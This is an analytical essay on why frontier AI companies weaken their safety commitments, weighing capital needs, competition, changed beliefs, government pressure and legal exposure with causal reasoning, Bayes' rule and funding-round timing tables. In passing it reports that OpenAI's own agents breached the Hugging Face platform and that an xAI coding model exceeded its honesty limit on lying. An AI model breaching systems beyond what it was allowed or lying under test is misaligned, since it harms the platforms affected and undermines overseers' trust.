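# Why AI Companies Weaken Safety Commitments: Telling Capital Needs from Competition and Changed Beliefs

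## What AI companies changed and the explanations offered

In September 2023, developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models, known as frontier models, began to publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing these models and for what the company will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one.

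Most frameworks use if-then rules. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add safeguards, for instance filters on the model's answers or stronger protection against theft of the model. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 rules required the company to delay release if it could not put the safeguards in place right away. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are inadequate.

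Companies never presented these rules as permanent. OpenAI described its first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as "a living document", so a revision does not in itself break a promise.

### Three forms of reversal

A safety reversal happens when a company permits something its earlier safety policy ruled out, skips something the policy required, or drops a promise the policy made. One form is relaxing a use policy to allow an application the company used to forbid. Military work is the usual example.

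Shortened testing means giving safety checks less time than before or skipping a step that the company's own rules call for. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check a major model. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes that report and includes OpenAI's denial that it was compromising on safety.

A company weakens a commitment when it changes the promise itself. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher treats this as the most important recent case. Outside reviewers quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated their safety commitments.

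A single revision can reverse several commitments. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it stopped counting mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). It also added a competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. Other changes are hard to confirm. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and for Google DeepMind, the best record is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compares successive versions of both companies' rules.

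| Date | Company | What changed | Form | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | OpenAI | Removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses | Use policy | OpenAI's usage policies |
| Feb 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Use policy | Google's AI Principles |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Reportedly cut checks on a major model to under a week | Testing | *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* |
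| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk; added a competitor clause | Commitment | Goldman and Kahn |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats one security standard must stop | Commitment | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 |
| Aug 2025 | xAI | Withdrew a promise of outside testing of its safeguards | Commitment | Stelling and colleagues |
| Aug 2025 | xAI | Released a coding model that failed its own honesty limit | Testing | Gallagher |
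| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | Allowed comparison with rivals' risk to justify a release | Commitment | Stelling and colleagues |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics say its rules required | Testing | Gallagher |
| Feb 2026 | Google | Released an upgraded Deep Think mode on the strength of an older model's published evaluations | Testing | Gallagher |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Removed its pause commitment | Commitment | Gallagher |
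| Jul 2026 | OpenAI | Reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes | Testing | Constantin |

The table omits every case in which a company tightened its rules, so it cannot show the overall trend. Several rows also rely on a critic's interpretation. Gallagher draws on the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for such changes and violations. OpenAI responded to the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint by saying its own wording was ambiguous, and Google said it had run additional safety evaluations on Deep Think.

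### Why some developers need outside money

Capital dependence is a company's need for repeated outside investment to pay for computing power and operations. A frontier developer pays for chips, data centres, electricity and staff long before a model earns anything, and Gallagher writes of billion-dollar training runs. Google and Meta can cover such costs from advertising profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable older business and sold shares to cover the gap between revenue and spending.

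A private company usually raises the money through a funding round, a single negotiated sale of shares to investors. If investors put $10 billion into a company that both sides value at $90 billion before the sale, they own a tenth of it afterwards. The parties first hold talks and later sign an agreement. The money arrives either all at the closing or partly in later instalments, which may depend on conditions. These stages can be months apart, so "the date of the round" could refer to any of them.

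Cloud companies that rent out scarce chips can also have leverage over AI companies, since they can be as hard to replace as shareholders. Dependence on investors can also move from private funding rounds to public markets. By November 2026 Anthropic's shares were publicly traded, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported their price as the market's same-day judgment of a safety decision.

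### The explanations

Each explanation for a reversal implies a claim about what the company would have done in other circumstances. Stating that claim helps distinguish the explanations, which commentators often conflate.

If capital dependence is the cause, a company that could pay its bills without new investors would have kept its rule. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the argument in July 2024, before most of the cases in the table. As Gallagher reports it, they held that investors and compute providers will not tolerate safety commitments that impede returns, so even a company founded for safety must act like a profit maximiser to keep its access to resources. The Center for AI Safety, in its AI Safety Newsletter, made the looser claim that companies weaken their commitments "as profit incentives grow". A company that needs no new investors can still seek profit, so evidence of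 a commercial motive is not by itself evidence of capital dependence.

According to the competition account, the company would have kept its rule, whatever its finances, if its rivals had accepted similar limits or lagged far behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave this reason when he told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, accepts that there is a race but blames the companies for it. He argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that they stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

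Competitor clauses make competition an explicit ground for weakening safety commitments. OpenAI has one, and Stelling and colleagues found another in Anthropic's earlier policy. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if other companies lacked equivalent ones, but it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Stelling and colleagues worry that such clauses reinforce each other, because a company that lowers its standard also lowers the baseline for the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could penalise a careful company whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. The clauses show that companies foresaw competitive pressure, but not that it caused any particular reversal, since a company could write such a clause and never use it.

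A company may attribute a change to new evidence rather than to its finances or rivals, for example that models turned out more or less dangerous than expected or that the tests did not work. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), thought Anthropic had moved into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. That is a reason to revise a framework built on such methods, but less obviously a reason to promise less, since a developer that cannot measure a danger might equally slow down. Evidence can also lead to more caution. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its own agents breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging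 Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

Sincere updating means that decision-makers changed a policy because evidence or argument changed their beliefs, in a way they would have accepted without the financial benefit. New evidence and sincere updating often go together, but either can occur without the other. An executive may be persuaded by an argument that contains no new fact, or may cite a new fact that played no part in the decision. The condition about financial benefit matters most because it excludes motivated reasoning, in which a person sincerely believes something because it is convenient.

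Government pressure is another possible explanation. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity never uses the word "safety". More directly, the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, a measure meant for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic challenged it in court. Such pressure gives a company an obvious motive to relax its limits on military use, but it is less clear why the company would also drop a promise about pausing development.

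The last possible explanation is legal exposure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. This makes precise promises legally riskier than vague ones. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed compliance framework, which Gallagher reads as a way to keep its more detailed promises out of the law's reach. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them.

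Legal exposure explains these extra documents fairly well, but it is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's deletion of its pause commitment. If Gallagher is right, that commitment already had no legal force, so the company had little to gain in court by deleting it. The fines are also tiny compared with the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives for OpenAI, although a finding of violation could hurt a company in other ways.

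### Changed words and changed conduct

These explanations apply only if something changed, and a change in published wording may or may not be a change in practice. xAI kept its published promise to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Companies also sometimes delete a promise while their staff go on working as before.

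Outsiders know what AI companies do mostly from what the companies disclose. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government, divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues caution that a company with a zero may have kept its promise without publishing proof, and that it may have good reason not to disclose its security measures.

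Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each criterion received a score from 0 to 100%, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%. The scores measure only the documents' contents, against a deliberately demanding standard, and Anthropic's score predates its 2026 policy.

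Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, which let the researchers track the changes:

- xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version xAI said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" became "we may notify".
- Google DeepMind, moving from version 2.0 to 3.0, removed a numerical example from its threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old text spoke of acceleration "(e.g. 2x)" over 2020–2024 rates, the new one of acceleration over "historical rates". Three named oversight councils became an "appropriate governance function". The company also gave itself permission to justify a release by the small amount of risk it adds to what competitors already pose.

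Stelling and colleagues lowered the affected scores but did not accuse either company of bad faith. They argue that without a change log and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. For example, Google DeepMind may have deleted "2x" because it learned that nobody could measure a doubling reliably, or because it wanted to be able to pass the mark without consequences. The new sentence would read the same in both cases. The study compared only two companies, so it does not show how common such changes are.

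A single revision can also strengthen some commitments and weaken others. Gallagher describes xAI's August version as more complete than the earlier draft, which was largely placeholders, and it set a clear limit on how often a model may lie in a test. But Stelling and colleagues note that it dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft, and that Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded those for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the company's April 2025 rewrite as bringing "stronger requirements", while AI Lab Watch's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "clearly better" than the old version but still "totally inadequate".

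Published reasons help readers judge a change, but they are still the company's own account. OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its framework because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced, and pointed out in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the earlier version had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Anthropic published a long explanation of its 2026 policy and now keeps an archive of altered and completed safety goals. One entry in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original text of a goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards, the target date of January 2027, and the date in October 2026 on which Anthropic declared it complete. Readers can check the result against the original promise, which they could not do with the xAI and Google DeepMind revisions.

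## Why the explanations are hard to separate

Even a complete record of what a company changed wouldn't establish why. Competition increases the need for capital, capital intensifies competition, and both make some beliefs more comfortable to hold than others. Evidence for one explanation therefore tends to fit the others too.

### How rivalry, money and belief feed one another

Suppose a rival releases a stronger model. To match it, a developer needs better methods, more computing power, or both. Better methods make any given level of performance cheaper over time, but Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why this may not ease the pressure to spend. As computing becomes more efficient, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), but each developer also gets more performance from its existing budget (the performance effect). The biggest spenders can therefore still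 reach new capabilities first, and anyone who wants to keep up with them has to spend on a similar scale.

Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investments, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Rivals also bid up staff pay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a news report that Meta hired one person away from Apple with a pay package of over $200 million. A developer with no older business to draw on must raise such sums from outside, so competition makes it dependent on outside capital.

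Capital also produces competition. Investors fund a company to compete at the frontier, the company spends the money on chips and staff, and the resulting model raises the standard that rivals must meet. The rivals then seek more money from their own investors.

Competition and the need for capital both give decision-makers reasons to believe that caution is futile. If others will build the dangerous model anyway, a company that stops loses customers and influence and may leave the world no safer. If the pause also frightens off investors, the company may not survive to be careful later. Felstead quotes an earlier description of this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each thinks it gains by defecting. OpenAI foresaw this problem and promised in its Charter, which Felstead also quotes, to stop competing with a safety-conscious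 project that came close to human-level AI first and start helping it.

Antitrust law may add to the pressure. Felstead lists a joint pause as one way companies could cooperate on safety, but also lists restrictions on output as something that could attract antitrust regulators. Companies that would all prefer to slow down might avoid discussing it, even if their legal fears are unfounded.

### Confounders and intermediate steps

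A company might drop a safety rule a month after it opens talks with investors. A rival's new model may have caused both events, because the company needed money to catch up and wanted to release its own model sooner. Competition would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. The talks and the reversal would coincide even if no investor knew about the rule.

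The same dates also fit another explanation, in which the rival's model forced the company to look for money, the investors wanted faster releases, and the company dropped the rule to satisfy them. The need for money is then an intermediate step between competition and the decision to drop the rule.

The difference matters for anyone who compares companies. To find out what money does, a researcher should compare companies that face equally strong rivals, which takes the confounder out of the comparison. But to find out what rivalry does, the researcher should not compare only companies with equal finances, because that removes whatever rivalry does by way of money. Some invented numbers show how much can go missing:

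- A rival's release raises the chance that a company urgently needs money from 20% to 70%.
- An urgent need for money raises the chance of a safety reversal by 40 percentage points.
- The release adds another 10 points directly, whatever the company's finances.

The total effect of the release is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 points. A researcher who compared only companies that needed money equally would find an effect of 10 points, a third of the total.

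Over several years, capital and competition can also swap roles as cause and intermediate step. Money that one company raises this year pays for the model that frightens its rivals next year, and competition is then the intermediate step. In principle, dates can show which came first, but the relevant date is when the company effectively made the decision, and outsiders usually know only when it announced it.

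People also seem to disagree when they are describing different steps in the same causal chain. A proximate cause comes immediately before the event, such as a chief executive's belief that pausing would achieve nothing. An underlying cause comes earlier, such as the cost of staying at the frontier. A change of mind among the leadership and pressure from competition can therefore both explain the same decision. Someone deciding whether to trust that chief executive needs to know the proximate cause. A legislator who wants the next company to keep its rules should worry more about the underlying cause, which would remain after the executive left.

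### How a convenient belief can be sincere

According to the theory of motivated reasoning, wanting a conclusion to be true changes how people handle evidence, even when they don't intend to deceive anyone. They may check unwelcome results more often than welcome ones, or stop looking once they find what they hoped for. The theory also holds that people need a justification that seems reasonable to them and would seem reasonable to a neutral colleague. The effect should therefore be strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is about the dangers of a new AI model. Researchers have tested self-serving belief in experiments and in other industries.

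For example, if a positive result on a borderline safety test would delay a release, staff have a reason to rerun the test, and each rerun may be easy to defend. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, felt the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

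Sincerity therefore does not rule out money as a cause. Decision-makers may reverse a commitment because they sincerely changed their minds, but they may have done so because the company depends on capital. Even they may be unable to say whether the same argument would have persuaded them without the financial benefit, since motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning to the person doing it.

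A company can even adopt a convenient belief without anyone changing their mind, because doubters resign and investors choose founders who already think moving fast is the safe option. Everyone who remains could then honestly say that money never influenced their views.

### Why "what share was due to money?" may have no answer

Suppose a company reverses a rule only if it needs investors and also faces a strong rival.

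| | Weak rivals | Strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| Company has its own cash | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Company needs investors | Keeps the rule | Drops the rule |

In the bottom right-hand cell, removing either the need for money or the rival would have saved the rule. Money and competition therefore each look fully responsible, and their shares of responsibility add up to 200%.

Conversely, if either pressure is enough by itself and both are present, removing one would not change the outcome, so by the same reasoning neither is responsible.

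The problem remains when the effects are stated as probabilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a reversal is 10% with neither pressure, 20% with capital need alone, 30% with rivalry alone and 80% with both. Together the pressures add 70 percentage points. Capital need accounts for 10 of those points if it is added first and 50 if it is added after rivalry, so its share is 14% or 71% depending only on the order. Averaging the two orders gives 43%, but that is an accounting convention and adds no information about the company.

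A better question is whether this company, facing these rivals, would have kept its rule if it could have covered its own costs. That question has an answer, even if outsiders cannot always find it.

### Hermle and Leicht's argument

In July 2024, Hermle and Leicht made an argument that combines the need for capital with competition. They argue that a developer that cares about safety has to stay at the frontier, because otherwise it cannot study the most capable models, attract the best staff or justify the investment in computing power. Only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors can pay for it to stay there. These funders want profit, and they will hesitate to spend billions on a model that the developer might refuse to release on moral grounds. They could instead back a less scrupulous developer or build a model themselves. So even a developer that cares about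 safety must act as if it wanted only profit.

Hermle and Leicht concluded that safety frameworks, which no outside body enforced at the time, "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher quotes this as a prediction that came true.

The argument predicted events well, but it does not help much in telling capital from competition because it needs both. A company without rivals would have no frontier to keep up with, and its investors would have no other developer to turn to. Investors also could not threaten to withhold money from a company that didn't need it. Someone who blames competition alone would also have predicted that companies would drop inconvenient rules, so the forecast's success barely favours one explanation over the other.

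Evidence from companies with their own cash does not separate the explanations either, at least as Hermle and Leicht made their argument. They expect large technology companies to maximise profit too, so a reversal at Google would fit their view just as well as one at OpenAI. To isolate the effect of capital dependence, they would need a narrower claim, such as that a company in need of investors drops its safety commitments sooner than a cash-rich company facing the same rivals.

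One of Hermle and Leicht's main examples has the same ambiguity. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the board reversed course after 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Hermle and Leicht see this as a powerful funder overruling a board. But Microsoft was also offering the staff jobs doing the same work, which would have made it a direct rival. The board therefore faced financial and competitive pressure from the same company in the same week.

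The claim about investors can be checked separately, and in its strongest form it looks wrong. Fried and Reiter point out that investors have put billions into both OpenAI and Anthropic, even though at each company people whom investors did not choose have some power to put the mission before profit. Since OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, and a committee of the foundation can block actions relating to safety and security. On those matters, the directors must ignore investors' interests.

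Anthropic's arrangement fits Hermle and Leicht better. A trust with a public-benefit mission appoints directors, but a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the trust and remove its directors. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to discourage the trustees from sacrificing too much profit.

Investors will evidently fund companies whose overseers could put safety first. They may do so because they expect the overseers to hold back, since a veto doesn't hurt investors until someone uses it. These arrangements therefore don't show how investors react when a safety rule actually delays a valuable product.

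Hermle and Leicht also accept that caution can benefit a company commercially, since a safe and reliable model is often the better product. An accident can drive away customers and staff, and breaking a public promise can damage a company's reputation or invite claims that it misled people. Felstead recognizes such incentives too but thinks a race may distort how companies weigh them. These incentives are reasons to doubt that companies will discard their rules "easily", whichever pressure they face.

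### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

When a piece of evidence fits several explanations, what matters is how much better it fits one than another. Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a revised probability:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is an explanation and E is the evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the explanation before seeing the evidence. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true. P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence, which is the sum of prior times likelihood over every explanation. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of the explanation after seeing the evidence.

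Suppose a company that depends on investors has dropped a safety rule, and the evidence about why is that a cash-rich rival made the same change.

| Main cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital dependence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Competition | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Changed beliefs | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.45 | 1.00 |

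A cash-rich rival is most likely to weaken its safety commitments too if competition caused the first company's change, because the rival is in the same race. It is less likely to do so if changed beliefs were the cause, since the same argument might have persuaded both companies or only one. It is least likely to do so if the need for capital was the cause, because the rival did not need investors, though it might have made the change for its own reasons.

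The evidence is twice as likely under competition as under capital dependence (0.60 / 0.30 = 2), so it doubles the odds of competition against capital dependence, from 4 to 3, to 8 to 3. The evidence is also quite compatible with changed beliefs, but they become less probable because it fits competition better. If the rival had kept its rule, the posteriors would have been about 0.38 for capital dependence, 0.29 for competition and 0.33 for changed beliefs.

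Bayes' rule doesn't determine the likelihoods, but stating them shows which number people disagree about. Someone might argue that cash-rich companies tend to copy rivals that are short of money, and so raise the likelihood under capital dependence from 0.30 to 0.50. The posterior probability of capital dependence would then be 0.29, almost the same as its prior.

Repetition can also mislead. Ten articles that repeat one executive's remark are one piece of evidence, so multiplying by the same likelihood ten times would produce unjustified confidence.

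A more serious difficulty is that the example treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, when two pressures may both have been necessary. In a note added in 2019 to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can be related in other ways. One remedy is to add a row for "both were needed". But that explanation and capital dependence alone both predict that a cash-rich rival should have kept its rule, so comparison with cash-rich companies cannot distinguish between them. A company that needed investors but had no serious rivals could help distinguish them, but there is no obvious example among frontier companies.

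### Four tests for a single case

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event from detailed evidence about how it happened. Collier describes four tests, which he takes from Andrew Bennett and Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. Collier illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about a missing racehorse and its dead trainer.

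Straw-in-the-wind evidence slightly favours one explanation but neither proves it nor rules out the others. A funding round in the same quarter as a safety reversal is an example. Several independent pieces of such evidence can make a strong case when they favour the same explanation.

A hoop test can eliminate an explanation but does little to confirm it. If capital dependence caused a reversal, the company must have needed outside money when it made the decision. If the company had enough cash to cover years of spending, the test rules out capital dependence. Passing the test is only weak evidence for capital dependence, because OpenAI and Anthropic have needed outside money for most of their existence.

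An email in which an investor makes funding conditional on dropping a safety commitment would strongly confirm that the company dropped it to get capital, but the absence of such an email proves little. These emails may be rare even when the need for capital is the true cause, since investors can make their wishes known without writing them down, and executives can guess them.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A complete and honest record of the decision might do this if it showed that the board would have kept the rule had it not been for one investor's demand. Collier notes that Bennett considers such single tests rare in social science, but that a combination of weaker tests can sometimes achieve the same result.

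Under Bayes' rule, one result of each of the middle two tests changes the probability of capital dependence much more than the other. Take a prior of 0.30 and some more invented likelihoods. If a company has a 95% chance of needing money when capital dependence is the cause and a 60% chance otherwise, finding the need raises the probability only to 0.40, while finding no need cuts it to 0.05. If the chance of finding the investor's email is 10% when capital dependence is the cause and 1% otherwise, finding it raises the probability to 0.81, while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 0.28.

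How strongly a piece of evidence supports an explanation depends on what the investigator already assumes. In "Silver Blaze", the unusual knife found with the dead trainer is a smoking gun only if nobody would carry such a knife innocently. Otherwise it is a straw in the wind. Executives' statements raise the same problem. "We could not stop while our rivals kept going" would be strong evidence for competition if executives always gave their real reasons. But a company under pressure from investors might say the same thing because it sounds better than admitting it is short of cash.

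### What each explanation predicts

Competition and capital dependence both predict that companies will reverse safety commitments during a costly race, so a reversal alone is little evidence of which one caused it. Their predictions differ more for companies with their own cash, and for cases where one pressure eases and the other does not. But a company may not restore an old rule simply out of habit, so leaving the rule weakened is weaker evidence than restoring it would be.

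The predictions below assume that each explanation acts alone. Motivated reasoning has its own column because a financial motive can produce it even when every statement the company makes is sincere.

| Evidence | Capital dependence | Competition | Sincere updating | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Reversals come before or during fundraising | Reversals follow rivals' releases or rivals' own reversals | Reversals follow new findings or arguments, whatever the finances | Reversals come when a rule starts to cost money; the arguments gain favour at the same time |
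| Cash-rich companies | Keep their rules longer against the same rivals | Drop their rules too | Drop their rules if the same evidence persuades them | Drop their rules if keeping them would cost profit |
| Internal records | Investors' requests, cash forecasts | Comparisons with rivals' models and release dates | Serious debate, with conclusions that do not track the cost | Tougher scrutiny for evidence that supports the rule |
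| Dissent | Staff describe pressure from investors | Staff dispute whether rivals would really pull ahead | Critics dispute the evidence; people with nothing to gain also change their minds | People with the least to gain remain unconvinced |
| Once the pressure lifts | Rules return when the company can fund itself | Rules return when rivals accept limits or fall behind | Rules return only if new evidence supports them | The belief fades slowly once it no longer pays |

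## What the timing and terms of funding rounds can show

If capital dependence causes safety reversals, the reversals should come before or during fundraising. Anyone can check this because AI companies announce their funding rounds and most of their policy changes. But OpenAI and Anthropic raise money so often that many policy changes would fall near a round anyway. A list of reversals near funding rounds is therefore weak evidence until someone estimates how many to expect by chance.

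### Rounds, releases and reversals

The tables cover January 2024 to 20 November 2026, when Anthropic (2026) expected to complete its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock market. Most dates come from the companies' announcements, but those for the latest private rounds come from Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Valuations include the newly raised money, except OpenAI's $1.25 trillion in November 2026. The tables list only some model releases.

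**Anthropic**

| Quarter | Funding | Model releases | Safety reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q1 | 27 Mar: Amazon pays the last $2.75bn of a $4bn deal from 2023 | 4 Mar: Claude 3 | |
| 2024 Q2 | | 20 Jun: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | |
| 2024 Q4 | 22 Nov: Amazon commits another $4bn | | |
| 2025 Q1 | 3 Mar: $3.5bn at $61.5bn | 24 Feb: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| 2025 Q2 | | 22 May: Claude Opus 4 | 14 May: one security standard narrowed |
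| 2025 Q3 | 2 Sep: $13bn at $183bn | 29 Sep: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| 2025 Q4 | 18 Nov: Microsoft and Nvidia commit up to $15bn | 24 Nov: Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| 2026 Q1 | 12 Feb: $30bn at $380bn | 5 Feb: Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 Feb: pause commitment removed |
| 2026 Q2 | May: round at $965bn | Jun: Claude Fable 5 | |
| 2026 Q3 | | 22 Sep: Claude Opus 5.5 | |
| 2026 Q4 | 18 Nov: IPO priced at $83 a share; closing due 20 Nov | | |

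**OpenAI**

| Quarter | Funding | Model releases | Safety reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q1 | | | 10 Jan: military ban removed |
| 2024 Q2 | | 13 May: GPT-4o | |
| 2024 Q4 | 2 Oct: $6.6bn at $157bn | 5 Dec: o1 | |
| 2025 Q1 | 31 Mar: up to $40bn at $300bn | 27 Feb: GPT-4.5 | |
| 2025 Q2 | Apr: first instalment | 16 Apr: o3 | 11 Apr: report of shortened tests; 15 Apr: framework rewritten |
| 2025 Q3 | | 7 Aug: GPT-5 | |
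| 2025 Q4 | Dec: SoftBank's last instalment | 11 Dec: GPT-5.2 | |
| 2026 Q1 | 27 Feb: $110bn announced; 31 Mar: closes with $122bn at $852bn | 5 Feb: GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb: Codex released without disputed safeguards |
| 2026 Q3 | | 3 Sep: GPT-6 Astra | Jul: preparedness team reportedly disbanded, which OpenAI disputes |
| 2026 Q4 | Early Nov: about $11bn at $1.25tn | | |

### Which date counts

Investors have the most leverage during negotiations, when they can still walk away. If a company reverses a safety commitment at that stage, the reversal could be a concession that investors asked for or that executives guessed they would like. Between signing and closing, investors usually have to complete the deal unless the company fails to meet a condition, so a reversal then suggests that it was one of the conditions.

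If a company weakens a safety commitment soon after a funding round closes, the timing is poor evidence of a concession to investors, because the company already has the money. The exceptions are when it had privately promised the change, still expects an instalment, or is already preparing its next round. The company may also have made the decision before the round closed and delayed an unpopular announcement until the deal was safe.

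Anthropic's IPO stretched over nearly eight months. Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) described early talks with banks in late March. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, published the prospectus on 26 October and set the share price on 18 November. If all of this counts as "during fundraising", nearly anything Anthropic did from spring to autumn coincided with its IPO. A single step can also have separate filing and announcement dates. According to SmartAsset, OpenAI filed its own confidential draft on 22 May, but OpenAI announced the filing on 8 June.

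A round paid in instalments has more than one date. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made its last payment for OpenAI's March 2025 round nine months after the signing. According to Augment's page *Anthropic's S-1*, Amazon has committed a total of up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of it payable only when Anthropic reaches certain milestones. The same page says that Anthropic's May 2026 round included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised, so listing both the promises and the full round would count that money twice.

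### How many coincidences to expect

Suppose a reversal counts as close to a funding round if it comes within 30 days before or after it, which gives each round a 61-day window, including the day itself. If the windows don't overlap, two rounds a year cover 122 of 365 days, or 33%, and four cover 67%. If three reversals fell on random days, independently of each other, the chance that all three would land inside a window is 4% with two rounds a year (0.33³) and 30% with four (0.67³). Three reversals close to rounds could therefore be fairly surprising at a company that raises money twice a year but unremarkable at one that raises it four times.

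The windows for Anthropic's eight deals cover 458 of the 1,055 days in the period, or 43%. Only one of its two reversals, the removal of the pause commitment, falls inside a window. If two dates were picked at random, at least one would fall inside a window 68% of the time (1 − 0.57²), and both would 19% of the time. With so few events, the test could not have produced strong evidence for any explanation, even if both reversals had fallen inside.

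OpenAI raised larger sums less often, and its four rounds cover only about 22% of the days if each counts from its announcement. Three of the five reversals in its table fall inside a window, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. That looks like modest support for capital dependence, but it doesn't survive two reasonable changes:

- The report of shortened tests and the rewritten framework came four days apart in April 2025, just before OpenAI released o3. If they count as one event, two of four fall inside, and the figure rises to 21%.
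- GPT-5.3-Codex came out 22 days before OpenAI announced its 2026 round but 54 days before the round closed. If the closing date counts, only one of the four falls inside, and at least one would do so by chance 63% of the time.

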